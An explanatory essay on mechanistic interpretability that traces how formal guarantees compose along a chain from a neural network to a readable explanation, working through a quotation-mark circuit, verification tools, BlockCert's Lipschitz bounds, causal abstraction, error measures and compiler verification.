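# Keeping guarantees along the chain from a neural network's internals to an explanation people can read

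## What stands between a neural network and an explanation of it?

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input to compute an output. Training sets the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a model has learned by examining the computations inside the network, not only its outputs, and to put the findings in a form people can reason about.

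Readable explanations of a neural network rarely come straight from its weights. Researchers usually replace the network with something more legible, cut the replacement down to the part that matters for one behaviour, rewrite that part as a rule, and describe the rule in words. We call the sequence of artifacts, from the trained network to the final description, a chain. A link is one step in the chain, together with the claim that relates the artifacts on either side of it. If an earlier link fails, the description can be true of the rule but false of the network. An end-to-end guarantee, which is a proved statement relating the final description to the original network, would rule this out.

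### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It then computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Each token first becomes a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through the layers of the network in the residual stream, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as the model's main "information highway". Layers do not overwrite the stream; they read from it and add to it. If h is the stream before a layer, the layer computes

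h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

so the stream after the last layer equals the original embeddings plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added on the way. Because of this additive structure, researchers can ask what a single component contributed, and what happens without it. (The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. It does little harm to the picture for one fixed input, but it involves a division and a square root, which make proofs over many inputs harder.)

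An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It then takes the dot product of one position's query with another position's key, and scales and normalises these products into weights that sum to one. Each weight determines how much of the second position's value the head adds to the stream at the first. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" to one position, where an MLP layer combines them into a feature for the landmark.

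Reading neurons one by one often works poorly because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron may respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. This is the usual reason for using a surrogate, a model that stands in for all or part of the network because it is easier to read or verify.

### One quotation mark, followed down a chain

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, provides most of a chain from a network's internals to an explanation people can read. In one of its 20 small tasks, a language model trained on Python is given code that opens a string with a single or double quotation mark, and it has to predict the mark that closes the string. The prompts differ only in the opening mark.

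The original network is an ordinary "dense" transformer, in which almost every weight is nonzero. The researchers train a second transformer as a surrogate for it. Most of the surrogate's weights are zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models), so each neuron has only a few connections. Maps called "bridges" translate the intermediate values of each model into those of the other at every layer. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, whose probability of producing a single quotation mark then rose steeply. This is decent evidence for one feature on one prompt, and the researchers call the bridge results preliminary.

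The next step, pruning, searches for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the average error on the task below a threshold while every other node is frozen at its mean value over the training data. Freezing a component at zero, an average or another fixed value is called ablation. The remaining subgraph of the network's computation is called a circuit, and is said to produce the behaviour. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It comes from a sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained on its own, and the circuit in the bridged model only resembles it, so the chain described here combines two of their experiments.

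An early MLP layer in the circuit turns the opening quotation mark into two signals. The detector signal is positive for either kind of mark, while the type signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 then uses the detector as its key and the type signal as its value. Its query at the last position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark. It copies the type signal to the last position, where the signal raises the logit of the matching mark.

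A distilled program, meaning readable code or a logical formula meant to compute what the circuit computes, could be as short as this:

```
def closing_mark(tokens):
    for token in tokens:
        if '"' in token: return '"'
        if "'" in token: return "'"
```

And the sentence at the end of the chain: *the model closes a string with the kind of mark that opened it.*

M is the original network, S the surrogate, C the circuit and P the program. The projected decision of F on input x, written d(F, x), is whichever of the two marks gets the higher logit, ignoring all other tokens. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses projected decisions to turn explanations of circuits into statements that a solver can check. If D is the set of inputs under discussion, the four links need something like the following.

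| Link | Claim that would have to hold |
|---|---|
| Network to surrogate | d(S, x) = d(M, x) for every x in D |
| Surrogate to circuit | d(C, x) = d(S, x) for every x in D, with everything outside C at its ablation value |
| Circuit to program | P(x) = d(C, x) for every x in D |
| Program to sentence | A person who has only the sentence predicts P(x) correctly for every x in D |

If the first three hold exactly, for the same D and the same d, then P(x) = d(M, x) follows by substitution. Approximate links need more care because a small error in one layer may grow in the next.

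Even the exact version establishes only what the network outputs on D, and most people also want an explanation of how it produces those outputs. A lookup table with one entry per input would satisfy the same equation. To claim that the network finds the opening mark and copies its type, a researcher also has to relate the internals of the artifacts. This is why Gao and colleagues also run the reverse test. They ablate the few nodes in the circuit, leave the rest of the network intact, and find that performance on the task collapses.

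The last link, to an explanation in words, also allows more than one result. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes the same circuit weight by weight, with one neuron that fires on double marks and another that fires on single marks, rather than a detector and a type signal. The two accounts are compatible if the detector is roughly the sum of those neurons and the type signal is roughly their difference. But they describe the same few numbers differently, and no equation determines which description to choose.

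### Domain, agreement, evidence

The claims in the table have no meaning until D is specified. D is the declared domain, the set of inputs over which a claim is stated and proved. The program above copies the first quotation mark in the text. A variant that copies the most recent one gives the same answer on every input with exactly one mark, but the opposite answer on a double-quoted string that contains an apostrophe. So a claim that the program matches the circuit can be true on one set of inputs and false on a slightly larger one.

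Gao and colleagues limit their confidence in the quotation-mark mechanism to their task distribution, and a related task shows why this caution is reasonable. Their model closes nested lists by averaging a "bracket" signal over the whole context. A long enough list dilutes the average, and even the unpruned model then predicts the wrong bracket. They found this failure by reasoning from the circuit, which is evidence in the circuit's favour. The failure also means that the description "the model counts nesting depth" is false for long lists.

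The measure of agreement also needs to be explicit. The projected decision is a weak measure because a network could give its highest logit to a comma and still count as agreeing about quotation marks. An average loss, such as the one used for the pruning threshold, is weak because it allows wrong answers on some prompts if the answers on the rest are good enough. A bound on the distance between two vectors in the residual stream covers every output at once, but it guarantees a decision only where the gap between the two logits is larger than any change the error could cause.

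Testing a claim on chosen examples shows that it holds on those examples. A statistical bound extends the claim to a distribution. If 1,000 prompts drawn independently at random from the distribution produce no disagreement, then the rate of disagreement on that distribution is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound doesn't show where any remaining disagreements lie, and it no longer applies if the inputs come from another source, such as an adversary. A proof shows that the claim holds for every input in the declared domain.

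When a model has a small, finite set of possible inputs, running it on all of them can prove a claim about its behavior on them. Somani does this for a toy model with 128 possible inputs per task. This soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different ten-token inputs.

Passing tests does not prove that a program matches a circuit. In another experiment, Somani started from quotation-mark artifacts derived from the work of Gao and colleagues and synthesised a short program that agreed with all the examples used to fit or select it. A solver then searched a bounded, simplified domain and found an input on which the program and the circuit disagreed: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program chose a double mark, as the English sentence predicts, but the circuit chose a single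 one.

### What the verification tools do

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver takes a set of constraints over numbers and truth values and looks for an assignment that satisfies all of them. In the usual design, which *Satisfiability Checking and Symbolic Computation* (2016) describes, one component proposes a way to make the logical skeleton of the formula true, and a second, specialised in arithmetic or some other theory, checks whether the proposal is consistent. To prove a property, one has the solver search for a violation, such as an x between 0 and 1 for which max(0, 2x − 1) exceeds x. Here the solver returns "unsat", which proves that no such x exists anywhere in the interval. If the interval runs from 0 to 2 instead, it returns "sat" with a value such as x = 1.5. Microsoft's solver Z3 can also return "unknown" when it cannot settle a problem, as *Bounded Invariant Checking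 for Stateflow* (2022) notes. Products of variables make that answer more likely, and attention contains many of them because it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values.

A bound-propagating verifier starts with a range for each input number and computes, layer by layer, a range certain to contain every value that each neuron can take. If the lower bound on the logit for the double mark exceeds the upper bound on the logit for the single one, the decision is the same across the whole input region. These bounds are certified, but they may be too loose to be useful. Suppose two neurons both equal an input z between 0 and 1, and a third computes their difference. The true value is always 0, yet simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, because it does not track that the two neurons are always equal. Better verifiers use linear formulas in the inputs instead of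 bare intervals, and split the region into pieces when the bound remains loose. Failure to prove a property does not show that the property is false, since it may only mean that the bound is too loose. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) describes the reach of current tools of this family, such as α,β-CROWN, as "moderately sized models".

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a machine to check each inference. A person or an AI system supplies the proof, sometimes with automated help, and the assistant either accepts it or shows where the argument fails. The method's strength is that one theorem can cover every input length, or every network of a given shape. For instance, Andric used Lean to prove a bound on how far a whole model can drift when each of its layers has a small error. The theorem holds for any layers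 that satisfy its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the layers of a real transformer satisfy them. Andric says he cannot currently prove the convenient version of those assumptions for real models.

### Proof-carrying code and the plan to distil networks

The idea of sending a proof along with an artifact comes from operating systems. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) aimed to let the kernel, the core of an operating system, run machine code from an untrusted source. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the method in detail. The host, which will run the code, publishes a safety policy. A mechanical procedure uses the code and the policy to compute a logical formula, the verification condition, whose truth implies that the code obeys the policy. The producer of the code proves the formula, which is the hard part, and attaches the proof.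 The host recomputes the formula, checks the proof and, if it passes, can run the code any number of times without further checks.

This approach is attractive because it has a small trusted base, the set of things that must be correct although nobody has proved them. The host has to trust its proof checker and its own policy, but not the compiler or the producer. Most tampering with the code or the proof makes the check fail, and any altered code that still passes is still safe.

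However, the certificate covers only the policy. Necula works through a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires the routine to read only valid memory and return an integer, but it does not require that integer to be the sum. Explanations need statements about what the code computes, which are usually much harder to write down and prove.

Andric extends the scheme to transformers. Each surrogate layer comes with a file that records the layer's measured error on a set of prompts and cryptographic fingerprints of the data, and anyone can recompute the numbers. He distinguishes these certificates from proofs because they are repeatable measurements on finitely many prompts. Papers in this literature use "certificate" for both, so it is worth checking which kind each paper provides.

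In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn easily, not because a trained network is a better way to run the algorithm it has learned. Once training has found a good algorithm, other AI systems could use mechanistic interpretability to extract it as ordinary code. People would write a specification with AI assistance, AI systems would produce code and a proof that the code meets it, and a simple checker outside the AI's control would confirm the proof. One checker they cite has 300 lines of Python. Secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof. They expect no loss of performance, and they call this probably the only guaranteed way to control machines more intelligent than people.

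The argument for "only" relies on Gödel's completeness theorem. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some way of violating it must exist, and a capable adversary may find it. This is right, but the theorem doesn't limit the length of the shortest proof, and a proof too long for anyone to find or check is no help. The claim about performance is also more of a hope than a result. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves call the inner workings of language models too messy for easy verification, and the extraction step would have to turn those workings into code.

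In their plan, the network is a source of algorithms and can be discarded once the code is proven to meet its specification. Nobody needs to show that the code is equivalent to the network. An explanatory chain, by contrast, must link the explanation back to the network, because the explanation is about a network that keeps running. Somani's verified quotation-mark circuit falls somewhere between the two, since a program replaces an attention head inside the model and the proof is about a circuit in the altered model.

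The main published objection is that the proof moves the difficulty elsewhere. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes it in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which is aimed at Tegmark and Omohundro and at the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which they later co-wrote. That framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. Someone still has to show that the model matches the world and that the verifier is sound, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on studying the threats directly. The objection has most force against the boldest examples, such as drones that cannot fly, or DNA synthesisers that cannot operate, without a proof of safety. Faster proof search does not answer it, because the hard part is knowing what to prove.

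*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model of the world must be sound but need not be exact. Everything a sound model implies is true, even if the model leaves much unspecified. For example, "the temperature stays below 50" can be true without giving the exact temperature. A proof may also bound the probability of an outcome instead of ruling it out, and a monitor can switch to a fallback when reality departs from the model. These points answer the objection that guarantees require perfect models. They are a weaker answer to the objection that someone must establish soundness for a messy physical system, and the paper concedes that every approach rests on assumptions about the world that could be wrong.

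For explanations of networks, the objection applies less to the middle of the chain than to its ends. Whether a circuit and a program agree on a set of token sequences is a mathematical question that requires no model of biology or drones. But somebody has to judge whether the declared domain contains the inputs that will actually arrive, and whether a phrase such as "the mark that opened the string" describes what the program looks for. A different worry seems more serious for the middle. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may perform complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description". If so, there would be no short program to complete the chain, however good the provers become.

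## When do guarantees on single links add up to a guarantee on the whole?

Links that each hold exactly over the same D combine by substitution, as in the quotation-mark chain. Exact agreement is transitive, so it carries across any number of links. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) compares exact equality of outputs with several looser definitions of equivalence between two networks. Agreement on the highest output, or on the order of the top few, is also transitive, but agreement to within a fixed tolerance may not be. If the tolerance is 1, a network that outputs 0 agrees with one that outputs 0.9, and that one agrees with a network that outputs 1.8, but 0 and 1.8 differ by more than 1.

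The combined guarantee also holds only for inputs that every link's guarantee covers. If one guarantee is proved for prompts of up to 100 tokens and another for prompts with exactly one quotation mark, together they cover only prompts that meet both conditions. Adding links can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so every link could have a proof, yet almost no inputs would satisfy the conditions of all the proofs.

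The links' measures of agreement also have to match. Suppose one link preserves the model's top token and the next preserves the projected decision between the two quotation marks. These guarantees do not combine, because two models that both rank a comma first can still disagree about which mark ranks higher. They would combine if the first link preserved the order of all the tokens, since that order determines which mark ranks higher.

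### Tolerances and the margin

When links are approximate, the distance between the two ends of a chain is at most the sum of the distances across its links, by the triangle inequality. Whether the decision stays the same then depends on the margin, the gap between the two logits.

A chain of approximations is guaranteed to preserve the network's decision if the summed error per logit is less than half the margin between the top two logits. Suppose the network gives the double mark a logit of 3.0 and the single mark a logit of 2.0. The surrogate's logits are each within 0.20 of the network's, the circuit's are within 0.10 of the surrogate's, and a simplified circuit's are within 0.15 of the circuit's, so the total error is at most 0.45 per logit. In the worst case, the double mark falls to 2.55 and the single mark rises to 2.45, which leaves the decision unchanged. A fourth link with an error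 of up to 0.10 raises the total to 0.55. The worst case is then 2.45 for the double mark and 2.55 for the single mark, so the decision is no longer guaranteed, although the actual errors may partly cancel and leave it unchanged.

Bounding the error in the gap directly is often better. A surrogate that raises both logits by 0.20 has an error of 0.20 per logit but no error in the gap. If every link bounds the change in the gap, the sum of these bounds only has to stay under the full margin.

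The margin differs from input to input, so a guarantee over D needs the smallest margin in D. The guarantee can leave out inputs with small margins, but only if there is a way to identify them. The margin can be taken from either end of the chain. If the circuit's margin exceeds twice the summed error per logit, the network makes the same decision, and the circuit is usually much easier to analyse than the network. A distilled program that returns only a mark has no logits and so no margin. The link from circuit to program therefore has to preserve the decision exactly, and only the earlier links can have any error.

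### Failure rates

For many links, the guarantee is only a limit on how often the link fails. Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the network on at most 1 per cent of prompts, the circuit with the surrogate on at most 2 per cent, and the program with the circuit on at most 0.5 per cent. Wherever the program and the network disagree, at least one link has failed, so they disagree on at most 3.5 per cent of prompts. This limit, called the union bound, holds even if the failures are not independent.

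The sum is valid only if all three rates come from the same distribution. Copying the first quotation mark and copying the most recent one might give different answers on very few strings of Python code but on a large share of strings of English dialogue. A rate measured on the code is almost no guide to the rate on the dialogue, so adding it to rates from the dialogue gives a meaningless number. A link with a proof over D contributes zero to the sum only if every input from the distribution is in D. Otherwise, one has to add the probability of an input outside D.

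The chances of error in statistical bounds add up in the same way. If three links are each tested on 1,000 random prompts without a disagreement, each has a 95 per cent bound of about 0.3 per cent on its rate of disagreement, but the three bounds hold together with only 85 per cent confidence. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each link needs about 98.3 per cent, which raises its bound to about 0.41 per cent and the bound for the chain to about 1.2 per cent. Comparing the program directly with the network on the same 1,000 prompts, again without a disagreement, would have given a bound of about 0.3 per cent. A chain is therefore a poor way to establish agreement by sampling alone. It is useful when some of its links are proved, or when the claim concerns the network's internals as well as its answers.

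### Layers that feed one another

In the examples so far, each artifact received the same prompt, but a surrogate for a single layer receives whatever the layers before it produce.

The claim about a layer therefore applies only to input vectors inside its declared domain, and even a small error can push an input outside it. The solver's proof that max(0, 2x − 1) never exceeds x covers only x between 0 and 1. If an earlier surrogate has an error of 0.02 and outputs x = 1.02, the formula gives 1.04, which is greater than x, so the proved property fails. Each layer's declared domain has to contain everything the previous layer can output, including its error. Researchers have tried to chain the layers of a transformer this way.

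Later layers can also magnify an error. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two inputs. Let Bᵢ be a layer of the original network and B̂ᵢ its surrogate, with Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. Let x be the vector that reaches this layer in the original, and x̂ the vector that reaches it in the stitched model, the one built from surrogates. Then

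‖B̂ᵢ(x̂) − Bᵢ(x)‖ ≤ ‖B̂ᵢ(x̂) − B̂ᵢ(x)‖ + ‖B̂ᵢ(x) − Bᵢ(x)‖ ≤ Lᵢ‖x̂ − x‖ + εᵢ

The term Lᵢ‖x̂ − x‖ is the inherited error after magnification. The term εᵢ is the new error, the most by which surrogate and original can differ on the same input. Starting from identical inputs, the error grows as follows:

after layer 1: ε₁

after layer 2: L₂ε₁ + ε₂

after layer 3: L₃L₂ε₁ + L₃ε₂ + ε₃

Each layer's error εᵢ is multiplied by the constants of all the layers after it, and the sum of these products bounds the error of the whole model. If no layer magnifies differences, so that every constant Lᵢ is at most 1, the model's error is at most the sum of the εᵢ.

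This is the theorem that Andric proved in Lean for BlockCert. He assumes that the error bounds and the Lipschitz constants hold on the whole space of vectors, which makes containment automatic and the assumptions very demanding. (He also assumes a Lipschitz constant for the original layers, but the proof above needs one only for the surrogates.)

### What BlockCert measured

BlockCert works on one transformer layer, or residual block, at a time. It runs the original model on a set of prompts and records each block's inputs and outputs. It then writes out a surrogate block as explicit arrays of weights, masks and position tables, which a small Python interpreter applies in a fixed order.

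Besides the measured errors, the certificate records three coverage measures. Activation coverage is the fraction of tokens for which the surrogate's output is within a small distance, such as 0.01, of the original's. Path coverage is the fraction of tokens for which all discrete choices, such as attention masks, match. Loss coverage is the share of the model's total loss that comes from tokens whose loss barely changes when the surrogate replaces the block. Andric typically certifies a block when activation coverage reaches 0.94 and loss coverage reaches 0.9. The surrogate for a certified block may therefore be wrong by any amount on 6 per cent of tokens, but the theorem needs a bound on the largest error. Averaging across prompts also hides some failures. Block 15 of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, passed on average, although its coverage fell to about 0.91 on a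 prompt full of safety-related phrases.

The TinyLlama experiments used four short prompts (90 tokens in total) and ten harder "stress" prompts (251 tokens in total). For five of the model's 22 blocks, Andric reports both an error and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

| Block | Reported error | Bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 210,000 |
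| 10 | 0.011 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 490,000 |

Six blocks follow block 15. If all six had the smallest constant in the table, the error of 0.024 could grow to

0.024 × 160,000⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁹

by the end of the model. The same assumption turns the error at block 0, which has 21 blocks after it, into about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶. The largest difference that Andric observed anywhere in the residual stream of the stitched model was about 2.13. He says himself that the bound is larger by many orders of magnitude. It is a true consequence of the constants, and useless as a guarantee about any decision.

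Real amplification seems to be mild. In another experiment, Andric scaled the output of block 15's MLP down to a third to try to make the model refuse more harmful requests (by a keyword test, refusals rose from none to three out of 12). The edit changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the final hidden state by up to 42.23. That is a factor of about ten over six blocks, or roughly 1.5 per block, whereas the certified bounds allow 160,000. The bounds are so much larger because a Lipschitz constant describes the worst direction at the worst point, and multiplying the constants assumes that every block meets its worst case. However, the measured factor comes from a few dozen prompts, so it does not bound the amplification on other prompts.

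Adding up the reported block errors does not bound the total error either. Even if all 22 blocks had the largest error in the table, the sum would be about 0.9, which is less than the observed 2.13. So either the blocks magnify differences, or the true errors are larger than the reported ones. The reported errors are suspect because the paper's table labels 0.024 as block 15's worst error per token, while the text gives 0.0238 as the mean error on the stress prompts. If about 95 per cent of tokens were within 0.01, the rest must have averaged nearly 0.3 to produce that mean, so the true maximum would be at least ten times the figure in the table.

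Even correct maxima would not satisfy the theorem, because they cover only the 251 tokens measured and the theorem requires a bound that holds for every vector in the space. The proof uses each block's error only at points the original model reaches, which are the points BlockCert records, so the measured errors would be enough for the recorded prompts. But for those prompts one can run both models to the end and measure the final difference without the theorem. The theorem would be useful for new prompts, where there are no measurements.

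The other premise, a finite Lipschitz constant, also fails for plain attention, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves. If one token's vector is zero, its query matches every key equally well, so it attends evenly to all positions. A small change to that vector shifts attention towards some positions and away from others. The further apart the other vectors are, the more the attention weights shift, and the more a given shift changes the output. The ratio of output change to input change therefore grows with the variance of the other vectors, which has no upper limit. If the vectors stay inside a ball of fixed radius, a finite constant does exist, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that it grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes attention as only locally Lipschitz, with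 bounds that depend on the length of the sequence and the size of its vectors.

A local constant raises the problem of containment again. Andric used a bound-propagation tool to certify constants for the MLP parts on a ball of radius 1. Two points in such a ball are at most 2 apart, but the two models' residual streams differed by up to 2.13. When the difference exceeds 2, both vectors can lie in the ball only if normalisation shrinks the difference before it reaches the MLP.

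The most important limit is that in all of these experiments the "surrogate" block is the original block with its weights copied into a different file format. Andric did no pruning, fitting or distillation, and he attributes the errors entirely to numerical differences between two implementations of the same computation. It is therefore unsurprising that the stitched TinyLlama matched the original's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, to within 0.00006 at a value of about 253. The experiments show that the certificate format works and that checking it is fast, since replaying the whole model on the stress prompts took 16 seconds on a laptop. They don't test an interpretation, because the surrogate is no easier to read than the network. A sparse or pruned surrogate in the same format would provide that test, and its errors would probably be much larger.

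### Explanations with different variables

The Lipschitz theorem compares vectors in two models with the same layers, so it does not directly apply to the sentence "the model finds the opening mark and copies its type", which mentions no vectors. To relate that sentence to the network, we have to specify which internal values represent "the type" and what should happen when someone changes them.

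Causal abstraction is a definition of when such a description is right. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, interventions on the high-level description must produce the same effects as interventions on the low-level system. An intervention sets an internal value by hand instead of letting the model compute it. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, make this precise with a map τ from states of the low-level model L to states of the high-level model H, together with a map τ′ for inputs and a map ω for interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every input u and every allowed intervention i,

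τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ′(u), ω(i))

It must not matter whether one runs the network and then translates the result, or translates first and then runs the high-level model.

In the quotation-mark circuit, τ could read a positive type signal as "double" and a negative one as "single". If a prompt opens with a double mark and we force the signal to be negative, the matching high-level intervention sets the type to "single", so the high-level model closes the string with a single mark. If the circuit matches the high-level model in this way for all prompts and interventions in the declared sets, that model is a causal abstraction of the circuit. A lookup table from prompts to marks has no variable for the type, so it cannot express this claim. Passing the test is weaker evidence of mechanism than it may appear, because almost any high-level model can fit when τ is unrestricted.

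In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) restate an earlier result that exact abstractions are transitive. The allowed interventions must match from link to link, as the domains must. A link that covers only interventions on single neurons cannot support a claim about setting ten neurons at once.

For approximate abstraction, Beckers and colleagues measure the error as the largest distance between the two sides of the equation over all inputs and allowed interventions. The error bound for a chain then depends on the order of its exact and approximate steps. If H is an exact abstraction of the network and a simpler high-level model stays within α of H, the simpler model is also within α of the network. If instead a surrogate stays within α of the network and H is an exact abstraction of the surrogate, the error is bounded only by kα,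 where k is the largest factor by which τ magnifies the difference between a state of the network and the corresponding state of the surrogate.

Reading only the sign of the type signal can make k large. If two different marks count as a distance of 1 apart, and the network's signal is −0.01 while the surrogate's is 0.01, τ turns a difference of 0.02 into a difference of 1, so k is at least 50. If both signals always stay at least 0.5 away from zero, an error of 0.02 cannot change the reading, and k is zero. This is the margin condition again, applied to an internal variable. The factor k can be far smaller than a Lipschitz constant because it concerns only states that the two models reach under the allowed interventions, though someone still has to establish it for all of those states.

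Beckers and colleagues give counterexamples showing that not every approximate abstraction splits into an exact step and an approximate one. They also prove that when τ groups the low-level variables into separate clusters, one per high-level variable, there is always an altered low-level model that H abstracts exactly.

### Which error measures compose

Rischel and Weichwald require that the error of a two-step abstraction be at most the sum of the errors of its steps. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a very common measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts draws from another, does not meet this requirement. They give the example of a model of a room with two air conditioners. For a particular pair of settings, removing the effect of one air conditioner on the temperature gives a divergence of 0.22, and then removing the effect of the other gives 0.39. The divergence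 between the full model and the final one is 1.52, more than the sum of 0.61. The full model predicts a temperature above the lowest reading in 39 per cent of cases, while the final one almost never does. They also prove that the total KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence of each step is arbitrarily small.

They use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. If a fair coin decides which of two distributions to draw from, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the draw gives about the coin. Its square root is a distance between 0 and 1. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, and later processing cannot increase it, because processing a draw cannot make it more informative about the coin. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the step errors, with no Lipschitz constants. In the example, the steps have errors of 0.2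 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, within the sum of 0.42.

I think that only partly avoids the 10²⁹. A network computes one vector from a given prompt. If the surrogate's vector differs even in the sixth decimal place, one observation is enough to tell which model produced it, and the Jensen–Shannon distance is 1, the maximum. The measure works well for next-token probabilities and for coarse variables such as "double" and "single". Raw activations need a distance that treats close vectors as close, but later layers can increase that distance. Rischel and Weichwald similarly note that the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the outcomes are, composes only if the maps between the models never increase distances.

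| Measure of error | What happens across links |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Stays exact on the shared domain |
| Largest distance over all inputs | Adds; later layers may multiply it |
| Average distance | Adds if every link uses the same distribution; later layers may multiply it |
| Rate of disagreement | Adds if every link uses the same distribution |
| Probability that the distance reaches a threshold | The probabilities add, and so do the thresholds |
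| Difference in average loss | Adds, but does not bound disagreement on any prompt |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | Adds; later processing cannot enlarge it |
| Wasserstein distance | Adds if later maps do not expand distances |
| KL divergence | No bound from the sum |

Average loss composes well but remains a weak measure, since two models with equal losses can make their mistakes on entirely different prompts.

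These distinctions matter for proposals that define a good explanation part by part. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component of a model to within a tolerance ε. They say that reconstructing the components "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". This is right when ε = 0, but for a positive ε it needs a rule for how the errors accumulate, which they do not give. The measures they suggest include KL divergence.

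For statistical guarantees about interventions, the distribution of interventions must also match from one link to the next. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared a small classifier of handwritten digits with a version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. Each test ran both networks on one image, replaced some of the retained units' values with their values from another image, and checked whether the networks still predicted the same digit. They agreed in 99.0 per cent of tests when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of replacement, but in only 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. The pruned network and the images were the same in both cases, so the 1 per cent failure rate from the mild test cannot be added to rates from severe ones.

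Asiaee also corrects for two habits that make such rates look better than they are. Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when they like them, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, so he uses intervals that stay valid however often they check. When they pick the best of K candidate circuits, he divides the permitted chance of error by K. A chain usually involves a selection like this at several links, and each of those links needs the correction before the rates go into a union bound.

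When a link fails on some inputs, one can also narrow its domain instead of accepting a poor average. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) splits the inputs into a region where an interpretation still holds when internal values are swapped and a region where it does not. This improves the link's stated domain, but that domain is based on tests, and the next link may well hold in a different region.

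## Is it better to check every translation or to prove the translator correct once?

We have to establish each link in the chain before we can combine them. We can either show that each surrogate, circuit or program a procedure produces is correct, or prove once that the procedure never produces a wrong one. Compiler researchers have weighed these two options for decades, and much of what they learned also applies to explanations of neural networks.

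A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. It usually works in passes, each rewriting the program into another form, so compilation is also a chain of translations. A bug in any pass can turn a correct program into faulty machine code without warning.

### What each approach proves

Let p be a source program and q the code that a compiler produces from it, and write p ≈ q for "q preserves the meaning of p". *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) defines a program's behaviour as whether it terminates, runs forever or goes wrong (by reading outside an array, say), together with a record of its input and output. Then p ≈ q means that if p cannot go wrong, every behaviour of q is also a possible behaviour of p. The code q need not have every behaviour of p, because compilers need some freedom. C leaves open the order in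 which some expressions run, and a compiler has to pick one. It may also delete a division whose result the program never uses, which removes the risk of dividing by zero.

A verified translator comes with a proof that p ≈ q for every program it accepts. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed leaving the compiler unproved. After each run, a separate program, the validator, tries to show that the compiled code correctly implements the source program. If the validator fails, compilation stops. Rinard's credible compilation (1999) is a variant in which the compiler also supplies a certificate for the validator to check.

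| Approach | What someone proves in advance | What happens on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Verified translator | For all p and q: if Translate(p) = q, then p ≈ q | Nothing more |
| Translation validation | Nothing | A validator tries to show p ≈ q for this pair |
| Verified validator | For all p and q: if Validate(p, q) = true, then p ≈ q | The validator runs |
| Credible compilation with a verified checker | For all p, q and c: if Check(p, q, c) = true, then p ≈ q | The translator supplies a certificate c, and the checker runs |

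A validator is also a program and may have bugs. Tristan and Leroy (2008) point out in *Formal Verification of Translation Validators* that validators are hard to test, because correct translations are plentiful but a good collection of incorrect ones is difficult to build. So they proved the validator correct instead of the compiler. If an unproved compiler's output is released only when a verified validator accepts it, the pair satisfies the same theorem as a verified translator, because any code the validator accepts preserves the meaning of the source program.

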